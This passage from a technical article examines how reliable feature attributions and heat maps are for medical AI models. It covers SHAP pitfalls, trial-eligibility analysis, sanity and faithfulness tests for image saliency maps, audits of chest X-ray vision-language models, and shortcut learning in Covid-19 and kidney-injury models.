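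This is weak reassurance for a boosted model. A sum of 500 trees, each four questions deep, is equivalent to a single tree up to 2,000 questions deep. That depth is still limited, but the proof for limited depth requires a sample with more patients than the tree has leaves. "Informative" is also a low standard, because ruling out a small part of the model's possible behaviour is enough to meet it.

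The theorems cover only methods with completeness and linearity, but other methods aren't necessarily reliable. The gradient, for example, is the slope of the output at the patient's exact values. Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because the slope can change immediately beyond that point. It becomes informative if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. For a tree, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, even when the patient's values are very close to the next split. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that even simple models can have misleading SHAP scores, by constructing small regression models that do.

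### Eligibility criteria for cancer trials

Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example of overinterpreting an attribution of zero. Ruishan Liu, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford University and Genentech investigated which eligibility criteria for lung cancer trials were stricter than necessary. They used the health records of 61,094 patients, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021).

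Their program, Trial Pathfinder, imitates a trial by selecting the patients who meet a set of criteria and computing the hazard ratio, which is the death rate under the new treatment divided by the death rate under the comparison treatment. A ratio below 1 favours the new treatment. In the Shapley formula, the criteria replace the predictors and the hazard ratio replaces the predicted risk. The researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio.

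The inputs here are rules that are either on or off, so the construction with potassium does not carry over directly. But a Shapley value is an average, and effects in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a trial has two criteria with these results:

| Criteria in force | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Adding criterion A first lowers the ratio by 0.05, and adding it after B raises the ratio by 0.05, so A's Shapley value is zero. But the decision is whether to drop A from a trial that applies both criteria, and dropping it would lower the ratio from 0.75 to 0.70.

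Recalculating the hazard ratio under the relaxed criteria gives better evidence. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that relaxing the lung cancer criteria doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio for survival by 0.05. This supports the relaxed set as a whole, but it does not show that each discarded criterion had no effect, because their effects may have offset one another.

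*Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* adapted the program to nine trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and again took values near zero to mean no significant effect. But as useful safeguards, the researchers repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the patients for each trial, and considered removing a criterion only if it excluded at least 5% of patients. They also ran everything on two databases of American health records, which sometimes led to different decisions for the same trial. In one database, the results supported dropping the exclusion of patients with previous heart problems for most of the trials with a usable result. In the other, the evidence was inconclusive, possibly because past illnesses were often missing from the records.

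The recalculated hazard ratios were encouraging. In one database, the program removed an average of two criteria per trial. The ratio for disease progression or death fell by 0.12 on average and did not rise in any of the nine trials. But the results for individual trials were very uncertain. In one trial, the ratio fell from 1.22 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.37) to 0.91 (0.62 to 1.36). The researchers also used the same records to choose the criteria and recalculate the ratios, which tends to exaggerate the improvement.

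### Querying the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can test its behavior directly instead of inferring it from attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model many times, which they find can outperform more complicated attribution methods. The individual curves in the previous section are a simple example of this approach, in which one predictor varies for one patient.

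Suppose the heart rhythm model also uses creatinine and bicarbonate, and the hospital sends an alert if the predicted risk exceeds 30%. A patient with a potassium of 5 has a predicted risk of 20%. The ward wants to know how likely an ordinary overnight change in the blood results is to trigger an alert, and how much of that is due to potassium. A small query plan could look like this, with invented results:

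| Inputs that change | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium only, set to 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 | 5 | 10%, 14%, 20%, 28% and 40% |
| All three, by the overnight changes seen in 400 earlier patients with similar starting values | 400 | 92 runs above 30% |
| The same 400 changes, but with potassium fixed at 5 | 400 | 18 runs above 30% |

The second row uses real changes so that linked values move together. If creatinine and potassium usually rise together, for example, they also do so here. This avoids most of the impossible combinations of patient values that marginal SHAP can create.

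The ward's answer could read: "About 23% of ordinary overnight changes would trigger an alert, but only 4.5% would if potassium stayed the same. With the other results unchanged, the alert comes at a potassium between 5.5 and 6." This answer describes how the model behaves and doesn't predict the effect of treating the potassium.

The number of runs depends on the precision needed. The standard error of a proportion p from n random runs is

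√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 23% of 400 random runs produce a given response, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 19% to 27%. With 100 runs the interval would be twice as wide. The number of runs needed for a given precision does not depend on the number of predictors, whereas trying every combination of five values for ten predictors would take almost ten million runs. Catching a rare response requires a different calculation. If 5% of realistic changes would trigger an alert, the probability that n random runs all miss it is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 59 runs.

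A user who doesn't know which predictor to ask about can screen them all with little computation. For a model with 61 predictors, trying five values of each in turn takes 305 runs, and trying 25 combinations for every pair takes 45,750. Attribution methods also cover every predictor, so they can still help the user choose where to begin, as long as a query confirms what they suggest.

A more serious difficulty is deciding which changes are realistic. That choice affects the answer as much as the reference group affects SHAP values, but it is easier to discuss with a clinician, because a clinician can judge whether potassium might rise from 5 to 6 overnight. Queries also require access to the model. A clinician with only a printed SHAP plot cannot run them, so a hospital should ask the vendor for a way to do so.

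### Repeating the explanation

If a team does report attributions, it should find out how much they vary when someone repeats the calculation. Several things can change between runs, and each has its own meaning:

| What the analyst changes | What a different result means |
|---|---|
| The explainer's random seed | The software sampled too few sets of predictors |
| The sample drawn from the same reference group | The sample is too small |
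| The reference group itself | The answer depends on the comparison |
| The patient's values, by no more than the laboratory's measurement error | The patient is close to a jump in the model's output |
| The seed used for training | The models themselves differ |

In the potassium example, a small reference sample can noticeably change the attributions. The predicted risks have a standard deviation of 11.8 percentage points across the cohort, so an average over 100 random patients has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The patient at 5, whose true attribution is zero, could easily get −2 or +2 points. With 1,000 patients, the standard error is about 0.4 points. Interventional TreeSHAP does not remove this variation, because its values are exact only for the reference patients it receives.

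The same happens with real data. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) computed SHAP values for intensive care patients with random reference samples of 100, 500 and 1,000. Increasing the sample size from 100 to 1,000 reduced the variance of the values for all 14 listed predictors, by factors of 5 to 21. The summed variance fell from 153 to 11 for age and from 57 to 4 for creatinine. In theory, the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the sample size, so the expected reduction is roughly tenfold.

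The choice of reference group can reverse an attribution's sign, and a larger sample does not fix this. The patient at 5 gets +10 compared with patients at 4, but −10 if half the reference group are at 5 and half at 6. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in absent predictors. Some versions produced similar rankings, but those that used a reference of zero did not match those that used real data. No version was best on all the numerical tests. Analysts should therefore repeat the calculation with every reference group that would make a sensible comparison. If the sign changes, they should report each result with its group instead of averaging the results.

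Small changes to the patient's own data are worth testing too. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that tiny changes in the input, the model or the reference data can change SHAP values sharply unless restrictive conditions hold, such as the model being smooth. Trees are not smooth, so if one splits at a potassium of 5.5, readings of 5.4 and 5.6 can get quite different explanations, even though the laboratory could have reported either for the same blood sample.

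*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses separate seeds for training and for the explainer to distinguish the variation each causes. It finds that a confident prediction does not guarantee a consistent explanation, so repeated runs of the explainer are still needed when the predicted risk is 95%. For a hospital with one fixed model, variation from the explainer is the more urgent problem because more computation can usually reduce it.

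A reasonable routine is to run the explainer 20 times with new seeds and new reference samples, and report each predictor's range beside its average. If the range includes zero, the plot should not show the predictor as raising or lowering the risk. A stable result can still mislead, as with potassium, which would get the same misleading zero in every run if the whole cohort were the reference.

### Planting a known dependence

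Repeating an analysis cannot reveal an error that occurs every time, such as a wrong setting or a mislabelled column. To find such errors, the analyst needs a model whose correct attributions are already known. An additive formula is the easiest choice because its marginal SHAP values can be calculated from the equation given earlier.

The analyst keeps the real patient records, with all their correlations, and replaces the clinical model with an invented rule:

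risk = 5 + 12 (if the patient takes the drug) + g(potassium)

Let g be 20, 0, 10 and 30 at potassium levels of 3, 4, 5 and 6. A quarter of the cohort takes the drug, and the average of g is 10. The explainer should then return these values in percentage points:

| Predictor | Calculation | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, taken | 12 − 3 | +9 |
| Drug, not taken | 0 − 3 | −3 |
| Potassium of 5 | 10 − 10 | 0 |
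| Potassium of 6 | 30 − 10 | +20 |
| Any predictor not in the rule | | 0 |

If the analyst uses the averages of the actual reference sample, exact software should match the table to within rounding. A clearly non-zero value for blood pressure, which the rule ignores, would suggest that the software is computing conditional SHAP and giving credit to predictors correlated with those the rule uses. Values that look like log-odds would suggest that the output scale is wrong. If the software accepts only trees, the analyst has to write the same rule as a small tree.

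Testing how the explainer handles interactions requires a non-additive model, such as the kidney model with creatinine and a toxic drug. The explainer's output can be checked against that model's correct values, which are 20 and 15 points for a patient with both risk factors compared with a patient who has neither.

The analyst can also plant the dependence in the training data, which tests the training and the explanation together. In a copy of the records, the analyst adds an invented code to some patients and raises the rate of the outcome among them, for example from 10% to 30%. After training a new model on this copy, the analyst checks whether the explanation picks out the code. If it does not, the analyst can switch the code on and off in the model's input and compare the predicted risks. If the risk barely changes, the model never learned the dependence, and the explanation correctly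 left out the code. If the risk does change, the model uses the code and the explanation missed it.

These checks catch honest mistakes, but people can also deliberately make explanations that mislead.

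## Making and testing heat maps for medical images

A chest X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels gives a classifier 102,400 predictors. A list of that many attributions is too long to read, so software displays them as colours over the image. The main methods are input gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion. They can produce conflicting maps of the same image, and a map can look convincing without matching what the network computes.

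### Four ways to compute the colours

The simplest heat map is the input gradient. For each pixel, it shows how fast the network's score for a disease would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

map(i) = ∂z / ∂xᵢ

Here z is the score, usually in log-odds, and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The software gets all 102,400 slopes from one backward pass, a calculation that runs from the score back to the image and takes little more computation than a prediction. The map has the same resolution as the image but is usually speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging their maps. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* points out that these maps also do not distinguish pixels that support a diagnosis from pixels that count against it. They cannot do so if the software plots only the size of each slope.

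A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the score depends only on the brightness of one patch of lung, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The score rises steadily from 0 to 5 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 5. If the patch has a brightness of 0.9 in a patient with pneumonia, the gradient is zero, even though the patch accounts for the whole score.

Integrated gradients, the path-based method from the previous section, avoid this. For images, the reference input is a baseline image x̄:

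map(i) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × average of ∂z / ∂xᵢ along the path

With a black baseline, the average slope in the example is 5 / 0.9 = 5.56, and multiplying by 0.9 gives the patch the full 5 points. With a mid-grey baseline of 0.5, the patch gets zero because the score is flat between 0.5 and 0.9. Any pixel that equals the baseline also gets zero, regardless of how the network uses it. Air is dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline can hide the evidence for a pneumothorax, in which air collects around a collapsed lung.

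Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. A convolutional network turns the image into feature maps, which are small grids that record where the network has detected each of many learned patterns. Grad-CAM uses the last set of these:

1. For each feature map k, compute the slope of the score with respect to every cell, and average the slopes to get a weight αₖ.
2. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add them all up.
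3. Set negative values to zero and stretch the grid to the size of the image.

L(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v)), with αₖ = (1/N) Σ ∂z / ∂Aₖ(u, v)

Aₖ(u, v) is the value of feature map k in cell (u, v), and N is the number of cells. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used DenseNet-121, a common network whose last layer has 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell represents 32 by 32 pixels of the X-ray, so the smooth outlines in the finished heat map come from stretching the grid to the size of the X-ray. A cell can also contain information from well outside its square, because earlier layers repeatedly combine neighbouring areas.

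Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. The analyst covers one patch of the image, runs the network again, records how much the score falls, and repeats this for every patch. The result depends on what fills the patch. In the pneumonia example, covering the patch with black lowers the score by 5, while covering it with mid-grey leaves the score unchanged. On a real X-ray, a black square may resemble air and a white one dense tissue, so the fill itself can look like disease. If both lungs show pneumonia and either alone is enough for a high score, covering one lung changes the score little, just as shuffling one of two near-copies does.

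| Method | Finest detail in a 320-pixel image | Computation for one map | Main choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 pixel | One forward and one backward pass | Whether to show the sign |
| Integrated gradients | 1 pixel | About 50 of each, with 50 steps | Baseline image |
| Grad-CAM | 32 × 32 pixels | One forward and one backward pass | Layer |
| Occlusion, 16 × 16 patches | 20 × 20 pixels | 257 forward passes | Patch size and fill |

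Halving the width of the patches quadruples the number of runs. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* also describes RISE as slow. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and averages the results.

Transformers, a newer type of network, can also provide heat maps. They divide the image into patches and compute attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. Software can plot the last layer's weights directly or combine the weights from all layers, a method called attention rollout.

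### Why a class activation map cannot confirm the score

Many convolutional classifiers end in the same simple way. The network averages each of its last feature maps over the grid, multiplies each average by a fixed weight wₖ, and adds a constant b:

z = b + Σₖ wₖ × [ (1/N) Σ Aₖ(u, v) ]

The inner sum runs over the N cells. The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the weighting can come first:

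z = b + (1/N) Σ M(u, v), where M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u, v)

M is the class activation map. Subtracting b from both sides gives

average of M = z − b

In such a network, Grad-CAM produces the same map divided by N, with negative values set to zero. The slope of z with respect to any cell of feature map k is wₖ / N, so αₖ = wₖ / N and the Grad-CAM map is max(0, M) / N. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight X-rays and found that, after rescaling, the two calculations agreed to within 0.00002 on maps whose highest value was 31.25.

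Suppose a grid has only four cells, with values of 6, 2, 1 and −1 for pneumonia. They average 2. If the constant is −1, the score is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. An image with a 2 in every cell would get the same probability, even though its evidence is spread evenly.

The network computed "pneumonia, 73%" by averaging the map, so a red area over the lung is not separate evidence for that number, although a doctor who sees the two together may take it as support. A false alarm also comes with a bright region, because any score above the constant requires at least one positive cell. Software usually rescales each map so that its highest value gets the strongest colour, which hides how large the values are. If all four cells were a tenth as large, the score would be −0.8 and the probability 31%, but the picture would look the same.

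The map adds the location of the evidence, which can expose a gross error such as reliance on a text marker. It is much less useful for spotting ordinary errors, as Chapagai and colleagues found at three sites. The equation does not apply to networks that have different final layers, including most transformers. Completeness has a similar consequence for integrated gradients, because the attributions sum to the score minus the baseline's score.

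### Randomising the network

Visual appeal often guided the development of early heat map methods. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed how unsafe this is with two tests:

- **Random weights.** The researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. They also randomised single layers on their own.
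- **Random labels.** They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, this network could only guess.

If a map stays the same after either change, it cannot explain what the network learned from the data. Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map after all the weights were randomized. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

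For integrated gradients, the signed values lost their correlation with the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But their absolute values remained correlated, and a viewer could still recognise the shape of a bird after several stages of randomisation. This is because integrated gradients multiply each slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black background stays at zero even when the slopes are random, and the outline of the object remains visible.

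Grote reports that Arun and colleagues replicated the work on medical models in 2021. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that they evaluated eight methods on X-ray models for pneumonia and pneumothorax and called for more scrutiny in high-risk uses.

This test can rule a method out, but passing it does not show that a map highlights the right places. Even a program that turned the network's weights into random colours would pass. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised only the last layer of their DenseNet-121, the average correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps fell to 0.03 on 200 X-rays. That result was almost inevitable because the last layer's weights enter the map directly, as the derivation above shows.

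### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

A second kind of test compares the map with the area where a radiologist has marked the finding. There are three common measures:

- the hit rate, which is the share of images in which the map's highest point falls inside the marked area
- the mass inside the mask, which is the share of the map's total attribution that lies in the marked area
- intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map's highlighted region and the marking, divided by the area that either covers

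None of these scores means much without a baseline for comparison. If the marked area covers 10% of the image, a uniform map has 10% of its mass there. An enlarged heart is so big and central that a map that always peaked in the middle of the X-ray would often score a hit.

The best-known benchmark is CheXlocalize, which researchers at Stanford and New York University published in 2022. According to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, it covered seven heat map methods, three types of convolutional network and ten findings, with an ensemble of 30 networks for each combination of method and network type. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven methods differed significantly from the human benchmark. Chapagai and colleagues used the benchmark's markings for 520 findings. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the marked area for 57.5% of findings with their DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a transformer.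 Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the marked area 88.8% of the time.

Low overlap has two possible explanations. The map may be wrong about the network, or it may correctly show that the network relies on something outside the marked area. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, separated the two by filtering the cases first. They worked with six vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and produce a written answer. The question was whether a given finding was present in a chest X-ray, and a case had to meet three conditions:

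1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from the marked area.
3. The answer stayed the same when the editor altered the rest of the image.

This left 3,940 cases in which the marked area had been shown to drive the answer. On the 1,880 cases with a direct yes-or-no answer, none of 11 existing methods reliably found that area. Across three datasets, average intersection over union ranged from 9% to 34% for Grad-CAM and from 9% to 13% for integrated gradients. A method that weights attention by gradients had the highest average of the 11 on two of the datasets. Its boxes there contained nearly all of the marked area, but only 39% and 23% of the boxed area was marked. A box around nearly the whole X-ray would produce the same pattern, so even these highest scores don't show that the method located the area well.

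The filter does not prove that the model needs every part of the marked area. If the model relied only on the edge of a lesion, a map that correctly highlighted just that edge would still get a low score. But this does not explain the low scores of maps that mostly highlight areas outside the marked one.

Xiong and colleagues also built their own method, MedFocus, which is occlusion with anatomical regions instead of square patches. It covers one region at a time, such as the left lung or the outline of the heart, and reports the one that most reduces the probability of the original answer when covered. MedFocus had the highest overlap on all three datasets, from 15% to 54%. Benchmarks of this kind are growing. *XBench* (2025) includes 36 findings in 12,601 cases, with seven models that match images to text.

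### Hiding what the map highlights

The most direct way to test a map's faithfulness is to hide or restore parts of the image and measure how the model's confidence changes. In a deletion test, the analyst hides the most highlighted patches first. In an insertion test, the analyst starts from an empty image and restores the most highlighted patches first. If the map is faithful, the average confidence over all the steps should be low for deletion and high for insertion. Both tests need a control in which patches are hidden or restored in random order, since hiding enough of any image will lower the confidence.

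The tests can go wrong themselves, as a breast MRI study from September 2026 shows. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, trained a transformer on scans of single breasts to distinguish malignant lesions, benign lesions and no lesion. They compared seven heat map methods on 116 test scans, with four ways of hiding a patch. Black and white fills used values outside the range of any real scan, and a third fill used the lowest intensity in the scan itself. The fourth way, attention masking, needs no fill because it stops the transformer from drawing on the patch at all. These are the deletion scores for random order and three of the methods (lower is better):

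| Order of hiding | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM scores 0.176 lower than random order with attention masking, but only 0.008 lower with black fill. HiResCAM does slightly worse than random with black fill. This is probably because black patches are so unlike the training data that they disrupt the model wherever they are. A team that tested only with black fill might conclude that none of its maps was better than chance.

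The order of the two best methods also changes with the fill, but they differ by no more than 0.01 and their confidence intervals overlap, so neither is clearly better. Gradient attention rollout did best when Poolpol and colleagues counted only the first 30% of the steps, again by a small margin.

Another pitfall is that a test that tracks confidence in one class favours Grad-CAM over plain attention. Grad-CAM produces one map for "malignant" and another for "benign", whereas plain attention gives the same map for every class. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes. Its deletion score with attention masking (lower is better) rose from 0.336 to 0.475, compared with 0.407 for last-layer attention. Part of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from information about the class, but this may not explain the whole change, because the averaged version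 also handles negative slopes differently.

The classifier classified only 57% of test scans correctly. This does not invalidate the comparison, because a heat map can accurately describe a mediocre model, but the ranking of methods may not hold for better models or other images. Attention masking works only for transformers, so developers of convolutional networks have to choose a fill for the masked regions and should repeat the test with several fills.

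### An audit of vision-language models

In July 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, applied tests of localisation and occlusion to models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They examined eight models or versions of models:

- MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, in its original form and in two versions fine-tuned to answer consistently when someone rephrases the question
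- LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general one
- CheXagent-2-3b, a chest X-ray specialist, which does not expose the attention weights needed for a map
- two conventional classifiers trained on chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, as controls with Grad-CAM maps

The first test compared attention maps with radiologists' boxes for 637 cases from PadChest, a Spanish dataset. For the original MedGemma, the most attended patches covered 3.7% of the true boxes and between 4.2% and 5.2% of control boxes that the researchers had shifted, resized or placed elsewhere. The fine-tuned versions did no better, and LLaVA-RAD's most attended patches covered only 1.2% of the true boxes.

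The second test used radiologists' pixel masks for 643 CheXlocalize cases. No map from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its mass inside the mask. A method that multiplies attention by gradients had the highest hit rate, with its peak inside the mask in 51% of cases, while Qwen3-VL's attention never had its peak there.

For the third test, Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each of 256 patches with grey in turn and recorded how much the answer changed. They compared this occlusion map with the attention map using rank correlation, which is 1 when both maps rank the patches in the same order. The correlation was −0.10 for the original MedGemma, −0.05 and −0.17 for the fine-tuned versions, and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL on a coarser grid. Integrated gradients and attention rollout also had negative correlations for all three MedGemma versions when compared with the size of the change, regardless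 of direction. On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for attention were about +0.06. The attention correlations are small and differ in sign between datasets, which suggests that attention is almost unrelated to which patches matter, rather than that it reliably highlights the wrong ones.

LLaVA-RAD was the exception, with a correlation of +0.14, but this is no evidence of a good map because covering patches had almost no effect. The model gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes the same problem more generally and reports that models without access to the image can be about as accurate as models that have it.

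For CheXagent, the researchers instead compared the effect of covering the radiologist's box with that of covering a random area of the same size. Covering the box had a much larger effect on VinDr-CXR, but there was no clear difference on PadChest. A model can thus rely on the right region in one dataset but not in another, which a single set of heat maps would not reveal.

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that both conventional classifiers pass the protocol on which the vision-language models fail. The results they report are less complete than that:

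| Test | Vision-language models | Conventional classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' boxes | No better than control boxes | No result |
| Radiologists' pixel masks | Up to 51% hits and 21.4% of mass inside | Both clearly better than with shuffled masks; one had 37.5% hits and 20.9% of mass inside |
| Correlation with patch occlusion | −0.17 to +0.14 | No result |
| Insertion, compared with random order | Differences of at most 0.024 | DenseNet121: 0.690 against 0.666, a difference of 0.024; no result for ResNet50 |

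The classifiers did better than chance on the pixel masks, which shows that this test can detect a map related to the finding. But some of the vision-language maps also beat shuffled masks, and one classifier scored no higher than the best of those maps. DenseNet121's advantage in the insertion test was statistically significant but only as large as the upper limit for the other models. The audit is strong evidence against using attention maps to explain these vision-language models, but weak evidence that Grad-CAM maps of conventional classifiers are faithful. All the vision-language models were small open ones, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

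### Faithful but implausible, plausible but unfaithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a clinician. Suppose a classifier gives a patient a 90% probability of pneumonia, and the developers cover parts of the X-ray with a fill that has little effect elsewhere:

| Covered area | Predicted probability |
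|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| The cloudy area in the lung | 87% |
| The text marker in the corner | 35% |

The classifier relies mainly on the marker, so a map that highlights the marker is faithful but implausible. A radiologist would probably prefer a map that highlights the lung, which is plausible but unfaithful, although only the marker map reveals the fault.

A faithful map can also look wrong when the model has no fault, because the network may use a related sign outside the area a radiologist would mark, such as congested lung vessels in a patient with an enlarged heart. A map can also look plausible when it depends little on what the network has learned. The heart and lungs fill most of a chest X-ray, so even a poor map will often highlight one of them, and integrated gradients can reproduce the outline of the anatomy even when the network's weights are random.

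The two properties did not always occur together in real models either. When Sadanandan and Behzadan covered image patches to measure their effect on the original MedGemma, 14.8% of the effect lay inside the radiologists' boxes, but only 8.7% of the attention did, so the attention map made the model look less sensible than it was. For Qwen3-VL the figures were 3.1% and 19.8%, so its attention map made it look more sensible than it was. In Poolpol and colleagues' breast MRI study, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in the malignant example shown, but their deletion scores differed widely.

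Ratings by eye measure only how plausible a heat map looks. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of a 3D convolutional network without knowing how they were made. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none accurately showed its core. These ratings do not show whether Grad-CAM misrepresented the network or correctly showed that the network relied on other parts of the scan, though the study treats the result as a weakness in explainability.

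Developers should therefore hide the highlighted regions, using at least two kinds of fill, and compare the results with hiding random regions before they ask radiologists for an opinion. If the model's confidence falls no faster than it does with random regions, there is no point in asking whether the highlighted regions make medical sense. If it falls much faster and a radiologist finds the regions odd, the model is worth investigating.

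## Using explanations to find model errors

Post hoc explanations are most useful in practice before a model is released, when developers check it for shortcuts. Developers can run the model on any input, so an explanation only has to suggest what to test next, and a wrong suggestion wastes time but doesn't harm patients. Researchers have caught serious shortcuts this way, mostly ones they already had reason to suspect. Explanations have been much less effective at revealing unsuspected shortcuts and at identifying individual wrong predictions.

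### Shortcuts in Covid-19 X-ray models

In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal publication 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models in the same way and examined what the models relied on.

The training data gave good reason for suspicion because the 408 Covid-19 X-rays came from scientific figures and websites, while the 112,120 X-rays without Covid-19 came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, would separate the two classes perfectly, so a model could succeed by learning to recognise the dataset instead of the disease. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the three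 researchers worked, calls this worst-case confounding.

The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the original ones also produced a large drop, even though all the Spanish images came from one region. DeGrave and colleagues then looked for other causes. Simpler models did no better on outside data. Counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19 did not help either, so less visible disease in the Spanish patients is unlikely to explain the drop.

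An external test can show that a model fails elsewhere, but not why. To find out, the researchers made heat maps with expected gradients, a form of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images instead of using one baseline. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the side markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

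The researchers also trained a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, to make X-rays without Covid-19 resemble those with it, and vice versa. The network changed how dense the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. On their own, these changes show only how the two sets of images differ. But the classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the new class, so the changes must have included much of what the classifiers relied on.

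Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. In one test, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. In another, they moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where shoulders usually appear in the Covid-19 images. As a control, they replaced 1,000 random patches of the same size.

| Change to one X-ray | Change in log-odds of Covid-19 | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
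|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | +13.85 | About 1,000,000 times higher | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | About 280 times lower | 0 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | About 700 times higher | 4 of 1,000 |

These edits are the most convincing evidence in the study because each one changes only the suspected cue and has a control. The figures are for individual X-rays, so they show that a marker can determine the output but not how often it does. The heat maps helped identify what to edit, but the average image from each collection could also have been used for this. Those averages show different markers and borders, and computing them requires no model.

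External tests cannot replace examining a model's explanations, because some shortcuts work in several hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that in both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. A Covid-19 model could use such cues and still do well on outside data. The researchers infer from the combined evidence that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease, but they did not measure the share directly.

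### Checks on a kidney-injury model

Health records contain no text markers to swap, but developers can hide a variable from a trained model and record how its predictions change. Tomašev's team did this with individual variables in the kidney-injury model from the first section. (Grote describes this as setting the variables' weights to zero.) The team also had the model predict future results of blood tests relevant to the kidneys. A model that can forecast creatinine has probably learned something about kidney function, not only about hospital routines.

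The team also checked the model's errors without an explanation method, by examining when false alerts occurred at a setting that produced two for every true one. Of these false alerts, 49% came during hospital stays in which the patient did have kidney injury, but the alerts were too early or too late to count as correct. Many of the others were for patients with known risk factors.

Grote considers the first two checks useful but says they cannot guarantee stable performance when a model has so many variables. Hiding one variable at a time can miss a shortcut that several variables share, just as shuffling one of two nearly identical variables barely lowers performance. An accurate creatinine forecast also doesn't prove that the risk estimate depends on kidney function, since one network can learn both the forecast and a shortcut.

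Incomplete medical knowledge is another obstacle. Many diseases have no known biomarkers that could serve as related targets. If an unexpected variable turns out to matter, experts may not know whether its link to the disease is causal or spurious. Testing in realistic conditions would help, but *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* cites a recent finding that most kidney-injury models have not been tested this way.

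### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues knew before they made any heat maps that their image sources differed, but developers often have no such warning. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation by planting shortcuts in hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

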